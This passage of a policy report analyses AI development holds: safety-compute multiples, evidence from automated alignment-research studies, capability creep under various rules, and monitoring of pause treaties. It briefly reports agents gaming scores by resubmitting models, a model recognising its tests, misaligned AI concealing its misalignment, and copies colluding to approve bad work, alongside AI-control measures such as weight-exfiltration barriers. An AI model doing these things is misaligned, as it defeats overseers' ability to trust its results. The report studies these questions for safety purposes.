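This example builds on *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Before the hold, a company uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. If it stops capability research and gives that compute to safety, the safety share rises to 55%, which is 11 times as much compute, as soon as the company reassigns the chips. Total compute in this scenario quadruples in a year, so safety research would then have 44 times its original compute if the shares stayed the same. A company that started with 10,000 copies of its AI model doing safety research could have 110,000 on the first day of the hold and 440,000 a year later.

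Progress would probably grow more slowly than the number of copies, because copies repeat each other's ideas and researchers tend to solve the easiest problems first. Suppose output grows with the square root of compute, so that four times as many copies get twice as much done. Output would then be about 3.3 times as high immediately and 6.6 times as high after a year.

Gan's own assumptions are less favorable. In his model, half of the usual growth in safety knowledge comes from studying models already in use and needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of safety compute, so eleven times the safety compute makes learning 2.16 times as fast. Learning is still 2.16 times as fast a year later, because in the main version of the model it depends on safety's share of compute, not the amount. In a variant where the amount also matters, learning would be about 3.8 times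 as fast after a year. None of these figures comes from measurements.

Under the AI Futures Project's all-inference pause, in-house safety labor would fall to zero. In this example, outside safety groups would have to buy 5% of the company's inference on the first day to replace that work, and 1.25% a year later.

### The example under each rule

The table extends the example to the other definitions under two assumptions. The company uses all its safety compute to run copies, and it moves all its capability compute to safety if a rule stops capability research without setting the shares. Each multiple is relative to the company's safety work before the hold.

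| Rule | What it fixes | Copies at once | Copies after a year | Output after a year, with square-root returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | Model size and most of quality | 11× | 44× | 6.6× |
| Cap on pretraining compute | Size of new training runs | 11× | 44× or more | 6.6× or more |
| Cap on prediction loss | How well each copy predicts text | 11× | 76× | 8.7× |
| Cap on post-training | Skill gained after pretraining | 11× | 44× | 6.6× |
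| Benchmark ceiling | Quality on the tested skills | 11× | 44× or more | 6.6× or more |
| Elicited capability, each copy tested alone | Quality of each copy | 11× | 44× or more | 6.6× or more |
| Elicited capability, each team counted as one system | Quality of each team | 11×, in separate teams | 44×, in separate teams | Probably below 6.6× |
| Total inference capped at its first-day level | Compute for running models | 11× | 11× | 3.3× |
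| All compute for outside customers | In-house research compute, at zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum shares, with 25% for safety | Share of compute | 5× | 20× | 4.5× |
| Nine-month model lag | Age of the research model | 1× | 4× | 2× |
| Risk ceiling | Danger of the whole operation | Up to 20× | Up to 80× | Up to 8.9× |

The figure for the cap on prediction loss is high, at 76, because the cap allows developers to reduce the compute needed to run each copy. This figure is based on the assumption that training efficiency triples in a year and that developers use the gain to build a model with the same loss and about 1.7 times fewer weights. If efficiency rose tenfold, the figure would be 139. Benchmark ceilings and elicited-capability limits allow similar reductions in compute per copy.

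The rules at the top of the table do not require more safety research. A company under a benchmark ceiling could use its old capability compute to serve more customers or develop cheaper models. The number of safety copies would then grow only fourfold in a year, as the company's total compute grew. A hold meant to produce safety research should therefore set a minimum safety share as well as a limit on capability.

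A cap on total inference makes sense if the main danger is a very large swarm of AI copies. In the example, the company could exceed 11 times its original safety labor only by taking compute from customers. A cap measured in FLOP allows more copies as inference takes less compute per token, while a cap measured in tokens does not.

Counting a team of copies as one system would close a gap in the elicited-capability rule, since copies working together can often do more than any of them could alone. Testers would give the team its combined token budget and apply the ceiling to the team's result. The company could still run 440,000 copies, for example as 88,000 teams of five, but the teams could not build on each other's work, and many would make the same discoveries.

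### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a hold in which the number of AI copies grows for years. The scenario, called Plan A, is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two countries start raising a shared capability ceiling in the early 2030s. In the mid-2030s, they pause at top-expert-dominating AI, which outperforms the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

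In the scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo's team, the AI population doubles once or twice a year during the pause, according to the summary of his 80,000 Hours Podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). After five years, there would be 32 or 1,024 times as many copies. If output grows with the square root of the number of copies, it would be about 6 or 32 times as high.

Kokotajlo thinks a decade would probably not be enough if only humans did the alignment research. He finds it plausible that a billion copies of an aligned AI, each thinking at 100 times human speed, could solve the problem in a few years. If each copy were as good as a human researcher, they would do 100 billion researcher-years of work each year. Even at only 50 tokens a second each, a billion copies of the hypothetical trillion-weight model would need 100 million H100s running at full capacity.

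Kokotajlo's estimate assumes that the copies are already aligned and not deceiving anyone. Plan A can't safely assume this, so it relies at first on control, which means keeping the AIs from doing harm even if they want to. Astral Codex Ten describes guarded data centers with connections so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch everything the copies do and report anything suspicious to people. Much of the early labor goes into making the copies trustworthy enough to do the later research. If alignment remains unsolved, the pause can continue.

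The plan slows progress in algorithms but lets the supply of chips grow. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, a contributor who had worked on the scenario for months preferred heavy restrictions on chips and less effort to stop algorithmic progress, and thought this could often gain 15 to 30 years by itself. It would also mean far fewer copies of the AI.

Which version produces more research depends on how much each extra copy adds. If the population doubles every year for five years, the copies do about 45 times as much work as the original population would do in one year, while a constant population would do only 30 times as much in 30 years. But if research output grows with the square root of the number of copies, the five years of growth produce only about 13 years of the original population's output, less than a constant population would produce in 15 years.

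### Ten known faults

There is little evidence so far on how much alignment progress extra AI labor produces. The most encouraging comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), an Anthropic study that asked AI agents to correct ten known faults in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

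Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared survey of the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one H200 chip and posted the result on a shared forum. The agents could not use answers from a stronger model as training data. A separate evaluator tested each trained model and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

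The score measured how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result a method closed. If the original model got 40% on a test and the trained model got 70%, the method had closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined several tests with a geometric mean, so a method that left any one of them unimproved scored zero. On all ten faults, the top method also improved the model's result on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

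Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents found a better method for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. If 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved each score by 3 points, the top-scoring one would look about 8 points better than it was.

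An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour. The agents did no better when they started from the researchers' ideas.

The agents' proposals also suggest why output may not keep up with the number of copies. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods took the same basic approach, and for power-seeking, 95% did, so a thousand copies of one model may have much the same ideas as ten. In two extra runs, the agents could pursue only ideas that an AI judge considered novel. The winning methods were more original, but their results in simulated conversations were mixed. The power-seeking method worked much better than the usual one, while the sycophancy method worked worse.

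Sharing results seemed to help agents working on sycophancy, which closed 23.3% of the gap with access to the forum and 17.1% without it. Each condition had only one run, so the difference may be due to chance. If it is real, a rule that kept teams of copies apart could reduce progress on a problem like this one by about a quarter.

In the experiment most relevant to a hold, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct faults in a slightly stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, brought the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The score covers only ten faults, and the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment.

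### Two rejected papers

The results were much worse when the agents had no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run its model, further credits for experiments, and full internet access, though the answers were not online. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

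The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents understood the questions and proposed directions similar to the authors' own, but they tested their ideas on small, handmade or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings.

A larger budget would probably not have helped. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although they could see the balance and were encouraged to use it. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterward. They asked AI reviewers for comments dozens of times. The reviewers never recommended acceptance and found many of the problems that the human authors later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

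Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers, because each needed days of work from experts on its question. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. The scaffold, the software around the model, does not seem to explain the failures, since a run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own scaffold had nearly all the same failures. But developers have since released stronger models, so the results may already understate what agents can do.

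The agents in both studies ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so the same model can do research well on one kind of problem and poorly on another. Where the quality of its work is close to zero, running 44 times as many copies adds little. More attempts would help only if a few were good and someone could recognize the good ones.

### When people have to check the work

If a hold allows many copies of an AI, checking their work could become the main limit on research. Chen and colleagues chose faults that existing tests could measure, and they warn that their results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise. Kokotajlo says in the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published that a capable, misaligned AI may realize that it is misaligned and hide it. Researchers therefore can't rely on tests to reveal every failure.

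A monitor also caught agents at Anthropic cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. At that rate, 440,000 copies each submitting one result a week would produce more than 10,000 dishonest results a week. Agents that tried harder to avoid detection would be a greater problem.

Suppose people have to do a fixed part of every project, such as checking the results, and extra copies speed up only the rest. The table shows how much faster the whole project would go.

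| Share of the project that people must do | 5× the copies | 11× the copies | 44× the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5× | 11× | 44× |
| 10% | 3.6× | 5.5× | 8.3× |
| 50% | 1.7× | 1.8× | 2.0× |

If people must do half the work, it makes little difference whether a rule allows 5 times as many copies or 44 times as many. A definition that lets developers make the copies more honest, or their work easier to check, would then be better than one that allows more copies. Benchmark ceilings and limits on elicited capability would rank higher because they permit these changes, and fixed weights would rank lower unless the rule allowed some retraining.

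AI copies could do some of the checking. The AI reviewers in the NeurIPS experiment were better at finding problems than the agents were at fixing them, which suggests that a company should assign many of its extra copies to review. But copies of one model may miss the same problems, and misaligned copies might approve each other's bad work. Using models from different developers would reduce those risks, if the hold left more than one developer with a good enough model.

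### When research needs new models

Every method in the Anthropic study involved training a model, so a hold would have to allow training as well as enough copies to do the research. The experiments were small. Half an hour on an H200 is at most about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so all 1,601 attempts together would have used at most about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. MIRI's draft treaty requires approval only for single runs above 10²² FLOP, so a compute cap at that level would have allowed the main study to go ahead unchanged.

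A fixed-weights rule might also have allowed it, since the main target models, with about two to seven billion weights, could fall under an exemption for small models. The same rule would have prohibited the repair of Claude Opus 4.8. The all-inference pause would have stopped all of this work inside the company.

Larger experiments would leave less compute for copies. If the company in the example used half its safety compute for training, it could run only 5.5 times as many copies on the first day instead of 11. It might need to do so because Chen and colleagues expect that some serious faults will appear only when a model works on its own for days. Testing a repair would then take many long runs.

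Long experiments also limit the value of running agents faster. With one chip and half-hour training runs, an agent can test at most 96 methods in 48 hours, however fast it thinks. If each run took a day, it could test two. Faster copies would spend most of their time waiting, so the company would gain more by giving them chips for experiments.

In that case, a cap on training compute could produce more safety research than fixed weights, even with fewer copies. Developers could run many small experiments in parallel, which would be useful as long as the results held for larger models. There is some evidence that they would, because in separate week-long runs, agents reduced all ten faults together in open models with 32 billion and 72 billion weights. But the hypothetical trillion-weight model is 14 times as large as the bigger of these, so researchers would eventually have to retrain the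 frontier model to know whether a method worked.

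## How capability can rise while the rule is obeyed

The copies working during a hold can become more capable without breaking the rule. If one of them writes a better debugging tool and the others use it, they can all finish harder tasks without any further training. Capability can also rise through small increases that the rule allows, or because governments and companies loosen the rule once it starts to disadvantage them.

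### Gains that need no new weights

Goemans and colleagues sort the improvements developers can already make outside the base model into three groups, which they call inference, systems and asset gains.

Inference gains come from using more computation on each answer. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open Chinese model, beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. If a company sought such a gain during a hold, each copy of its model would complete fewer tasks, so the company would get less research labor.

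Systems gains come from what developers build around a trained model, such as tools, instructions and teams of agents. In one of the largest recent examples, a scaffold with better memory raised GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games by 36 points. The games reward memory, so it would probably add less on other tasks. Astra also needed fewer tokens with the better scaffold, so a systems gain need not reduce the number of copies that can be run.

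Asset gains come from giving a model something that its developers and testers don't have, such as classified data, specialized hardware or government experts. For example, an intelligence agency could give a hacking agent its private list of undisclosed software flaws. Goemans and colleagues offer no measured example, because outsiders cannot test with assets they aren't allowed to have. The governments that enforced a hold would also own many of these assets, so they might be reluctant to let inspectors test models with them.

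A common way to compare such gains, taken from Davidson and colleagues' 2023 paper *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, is to estimate how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. Goemans and colleagues cite the paper's finding that specialized data can improve performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute. AISI cites a five- to twentyfold range for elicitation techniques, based on the same kind of comparison. When pretraining compute was growing about 4.5-fold a year, a fivefold gain equaled about one year of growth and a twentyfold gain about two. These equivalents apply to particular tasks, and the figures for two techniques can't simply be multiplied together, because the techniques often correct the same errors.

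More recent experiments, including those by McFadyen and colleagues and by AISI on larger token budgets, usually report gains in test points or hours of time horizon. Converting these gains into training compute requires knowing how scores on the same tests rise with training compute, which companies rarely publish.

### Half the stack

In an essay on data-center moratoriums, a contributor to an online forum divides an AI system's capability into six layers. The lower three are pretraining, post-training and thinking time. The upper three are the scaffold, the material the model reads before it starts work, and the model's surroundings, such as databases that people redesign for AI agents. The contributor argues that a moratorium restricts the lower three layers but barely affects the upper three.

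Progress in the upper half comes largely from text files and short programs. A scaffold may be a few hundred lines of Python. Early evidence suggests that written guides to a particular kind of work raise agents' success rates by about 16 percentage points. Automatic checking also helps, because a model can keep trying until a program confirms its answer is correct.

A capability hold would leave more than half the stack unrestricted, because it allows inference to continue and most definitions don't limit thinking time. The model's surroundings are the hardest layer to cover. If companies rebuilt their databases so that agents could query them directly, a model with fixed weights and a fixed scaffold would get more done every year, while its score on a frozen benchmark stayed the same.

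The contributor guesses that improvements in the upper layers might make a fixed model two to three times as capable, but not ten times, because the largest gains from techniques like these probably come first. The contributor doesn't say how capability is measured. If the measure is time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, then Epoch AI's rough conversion of 5 index points per doubling makes the gain 5 to 8 points, or four to seven months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. A tenfold gain would be about 17 points, or 14 months. AISI found a sevenfold rise in time horizon with larger token budgets, but this doesn't contradict the guess, because the rise came from thinking time, which the essay places in the lower half. A hold that didn't limit token budgets would have to allow for gains from both thinking time and the upper layers.

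The opposing view is that the base model is still the main limit on what these additions can achieve. In 2024, Google DeepMind's Big Sleep became the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw, using a code browser, a debugger and a model at or near the frontier. Longer thinking did little for early models and became valuable only after reinforcement learning made models better at using it. Goemans and colleagues observe that simple additions help less as models improve, while complex ones, such as teams of agents with many tools, can help more.

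This evidence suggests that the base model sets a limit, but that good scaffolding can add more to a stronger model. Teams of agents would have added little under a hold at 2024 capability but would add more under one at late-2026 capability, so the contributor's guess may be too low for a hold that starts late.

### When copies become a team

Running more copies makes a system more capable when the copies work toward one result and can finish tasks that a single copy would fail even with the whole group's token budget. A thousand copies fixing a thousand separate bugs get more work done, but the hardest bug that any of them can fix stays the same.

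Having copies of a model check each other's work is a simple way to raise capability while obeying the rule. Suppose a task has 60 steps, a copy gets each step right 97% of the time, and one uncorrected error ruins the result. A single copy succeeds 16% of the time. If a second copy checks every step and corrects four errors in five, the error rate falls from 3% to 0.6% per step, and the pair succeeds 70% of the time. The task length at which success is as likely as failure rises from 23 steps to 115. Assigning another hundred copies to other tasks would not change these figures.

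Coordination between agents often fails in practice. The contributor who described the six layers tried to run "code factories" staffed by many agents, with limited success and considerable chaos. Agents may need to become smarter before such arrangements work. Goemans and colleagues warn that widespread use of AI could produce a "collective capability" that nobody can predict from tests of one model. The swarm that attacked Hugging Face suggests that large groups of agents can already work together on some tasks. Teams of agents might therefore work poorly when a hold begins and improve during it, once someone finds a better way to organize them.

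Limits on weights, training compute and prediction loss would not detect an improvement that comes from combining models into a team. A benchmark ceiling would detect it only if the official setup allowed teams, and a limit on elicited capability only if testers built good teams themselves. A nine-month model lag would let a company combine old models into a team that does better AI research than any of them could do alone. Assessors under a risk ceiling would be most likely to notice the improvement, because they examine the whole operation.

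### Half a point a month

Any rule that allows updates needs some tolerance, because two tests of the same model rarely give exactly the same score. Suppose each monthly update may score up to half a point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than the previous version. After a year of updates at the limit, the model would have gained 6 points, compared with the roughly 14 points the frontier has recently gained per year. After 28 months, it would have gained 14. If the rule instead compared every update with the model from the first day, the total gain could not exceed half a point.

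Test scores are noisy even when the baseline is fixed. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Gemini 3 Pro was about 7 points wide, which implies a typical error of about 2 points. If a comparison with the baseline had an error of that size, an update that was really 2 points better would appear to meet the half-point limit 23% of the time. If a developer submitted five slightly different versions of that update, there would be a 72% chance of at least one passing, assuming the errors were independent. The regulator should therefore count every submission and retest any version that passes after others have failed.

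Limits on compute have a tolerance too, because auditors can't measure use perfectly. Larsen and Dean argue that their basic method for auditing companies' chip use would not be robust enough under the pressure to cheat that a slowdown would create. They think additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of total compute, a company with a 15% cap on capability research could use 21%, which is 40% more than the rule allows.

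Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, adds that a company could evade nearly any limit on research inputs, even one that doesn't mention compute, by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. For example, it could obey a model lag on its declared chips while using undeclared chips to run a new model for AI research.

### Pressure to loosen the rule

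A hold can also lose its effect when people change what it covers. Many exemptions are reasonable individually, such as those for safeguard classifiers, monitoring and safety research, but each gives companies another way to label capability research as something else. In Larsen and Dean's example disclosure, a company uses 64% of its compute for capability research and 4% for other research. If it persuaded the auditors to reclassify a quarter of its capability research, it could report 48% without changing how it uses its compute.

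In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and removed its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic still chose to delay pretraining that November, but the change left outsiders with less to rely on, because the company could decide each time whether to stop.

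*Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes a similar clause that OpenAI added to its safety framework in 2025. It allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable requirements. The clause protects OpenAI from being the only company to slow down, but if every company had one, a single such release could loosen the rules for all of them.

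Inconclusive tests can also let capability rise under a hold. Rodriguez reports that outside testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, partly because it recognized about half of the tests, and that OpenAI released it anyway. A capability hold should specify what happens when testers can't reach a conclusion, because letting the developer proceed by default would make it easier to release models that are hard to measure.

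Governments would face pressure from abroad to loosen a hold. The AI Futures Project suggests relaxing its domestic risk threshold if China speeds up. Such a rule needs to define how large a lead is enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington who wanted a larger lead over China how far ahead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. Qian infers from American policy that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". If no lead is large enough, the rule can justify loosening a hold at any time.

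The American lead over China in AI may be more durable than the debate suggests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy. ChinaTalk therefore expects limits on American compute or research methods to shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

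### Pausing now or at human level

The pressure to loosen a hold would probably grow with the value of the AI it restrains. Another forum contributor therefore argues that governments should pause as soon as possible, because a pause at human-level AI would be harder. The AI would be worth so much that companies would lobby intensely to continue. An AI able to speed up safety research could also speed up capability research, probably by more, because capability gains are easier to measure. Governments would also find it harder to catch secret projects if one person with a good model could do the work of a research team.

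The contributor acknowledges a strong counterargument. Many people already dislike AI, and if it takes many jobs, public anger could make a later pause easier despite the money at stake.

The AI Futures Project replies that time is "much more valuable" later, when the AI is smarter. The group is confident that aggressive pacing should start roughly when AI can fully automate coding. Its members' median estimates for that run from 2027 to 2030. But it also lists reasons not to wait. The government could change its mind, or AI could pass more dangerous milestones before people agree it has passed the first. Early limits would also set a precedent and give regulators practice. The members disagree about whether to pace aggressively today, though all of them favor a moderate trial now.

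The choice therefore depends on how much more a later month is worth and how likely a later pause is. Suppose a month at human level produces three times as much safety progress as a month now. If governments were less than a third as likely to agree to the later pause as to the earlier one, the earlier pause would be better on average. Gan's modeling of a single pause also favored an early start.

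Capability creep adds to the case for starting a pause early. If the pause started when AI was at human level, the same rule would leave more room for gains from scaffolds and teams of AI copies, and the copies would be better at finding those gains. An early pause also doesn't prevent a later one, although political support may run out before the second begins.

### Growing compute during a pause

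A hold that doesn't limit the supply of chips becomes harder to enforce even if capability stays flat. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, November 2026) models an agreement between two countries to pause AI development while continuing safety research. The follower starts six months behind, close to ChinaTalk's estimate for China. If it secretly resumed development on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, because it would progress more slowly without new ideas from the leader to copy.

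Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, with compute doubling every six months. After two years, the follower is no closer to the leader in capability, but it could catch up in less than six months by cheating. Inspectors have to detect cheating early enough for the leader to respond, so they need more intensive monitoring as the catch-up time shrinks. Eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to either country, which is 1.5 before monitoring costs in the invented units of the paper's example.

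| Month of the pause | Time the follower would need to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

The cost of enough monitoring passes 1.5 in month 18.9, after which neither country would voluntarily pay for it. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until at least month 31.8 of the planned 36. If it cost twice as much, the countries would never agree. Requiring both countries to do the same safety research, and checking that they do, delays the point at which they stop paying to month 25.5, because it makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable. If the leader needed two months to restart development after discovering a breach, that point would come earlier, in month 10.9.

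The result also depends on how evenly matched the countries are. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months from the start. At the basic monitoring cost, no agreement between the two countries would work.

"Enough monitoring" is a fairly low standard here. It means inspectors have a 32% chance of detecting a breach in time, which is just enough to leave a country worse off on average if it cheats. A country that cheated would still succeed about two times in three. To detect 90% of breaches in time, even on the first day, each country would have to spend 5.2 units, more than three times its gain.

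Gan's figures for national gains and costs are illustrative, so Gan does not present the dates as estimates of how long a real treaty would last. The shrinking response time is a more reliable finding because it follows from growing compute and does not depend on what each country values. To sustain the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the countries would need much cheaper monitoring, slower growth in compute, or rules that became stricter over time.

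Growing compute also matters when a hold ends. If compute doubled every six months for two years, there would be 16 times as much, and a training run that once took four months could in principle take about a week. The AI Futures Project calls this unused compute "dry tinder" and warns that it could cause a very fast takeoff if an international agreement collapsed. Plan A would let each country destroy the other's newest computers if that happened. The group expects a domestic hold to last only about a year, so less unused compute would accumulate.

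### Which gains each definition covers

The table grades the strongest version of each definition. "Closed" means the rule forbids the gain or counts it toward the limit. "Partly open" means the rule covers only some of the gain, or covers it only if testers or auditors look for it. The pretraining compute cap falls as training becomes more efficient, and every limit on training counts successive runs together. Both kinds of test ceiling use a fixed baseline, and their grades apply only to the skills they test. Compute shares and model lags have no fixed capability level, so repeated small updates can continue under both. Political pressure has no column because it could loosen any of these rules.

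| Definition | Better pretraining | Better post-training | Longer thinking and better scaffolds | Restricted assets | Teams of copies | Repeated small updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | Closed | Closed | Open | Partly open | Open | Closed |
| Pretraining compute cap | Partly open | Open | Open | Open | Open | Partly open |
| Prediction-loss cap | Closed | Open | Open | Open | Open | Partly open |
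| Post-training cap | Open | Partly open | Open | Partly open | Open | Partly open |
| Benchmark ceiling | Closed | Closed | Partly open | Open | Open | Closed |
| Elicited-capability ceiling | Closed | Closed | Partly open | Open | Partly open | Closed |
| Minimum compute shares | Partly open | Partly open | Partly open | Open | Open | Open |
| Nine-month model lag | Partly open | Partly open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
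| Risk ceiling | Partly open | Partly open | Partly open | Partly open | Partly open | Partly open |
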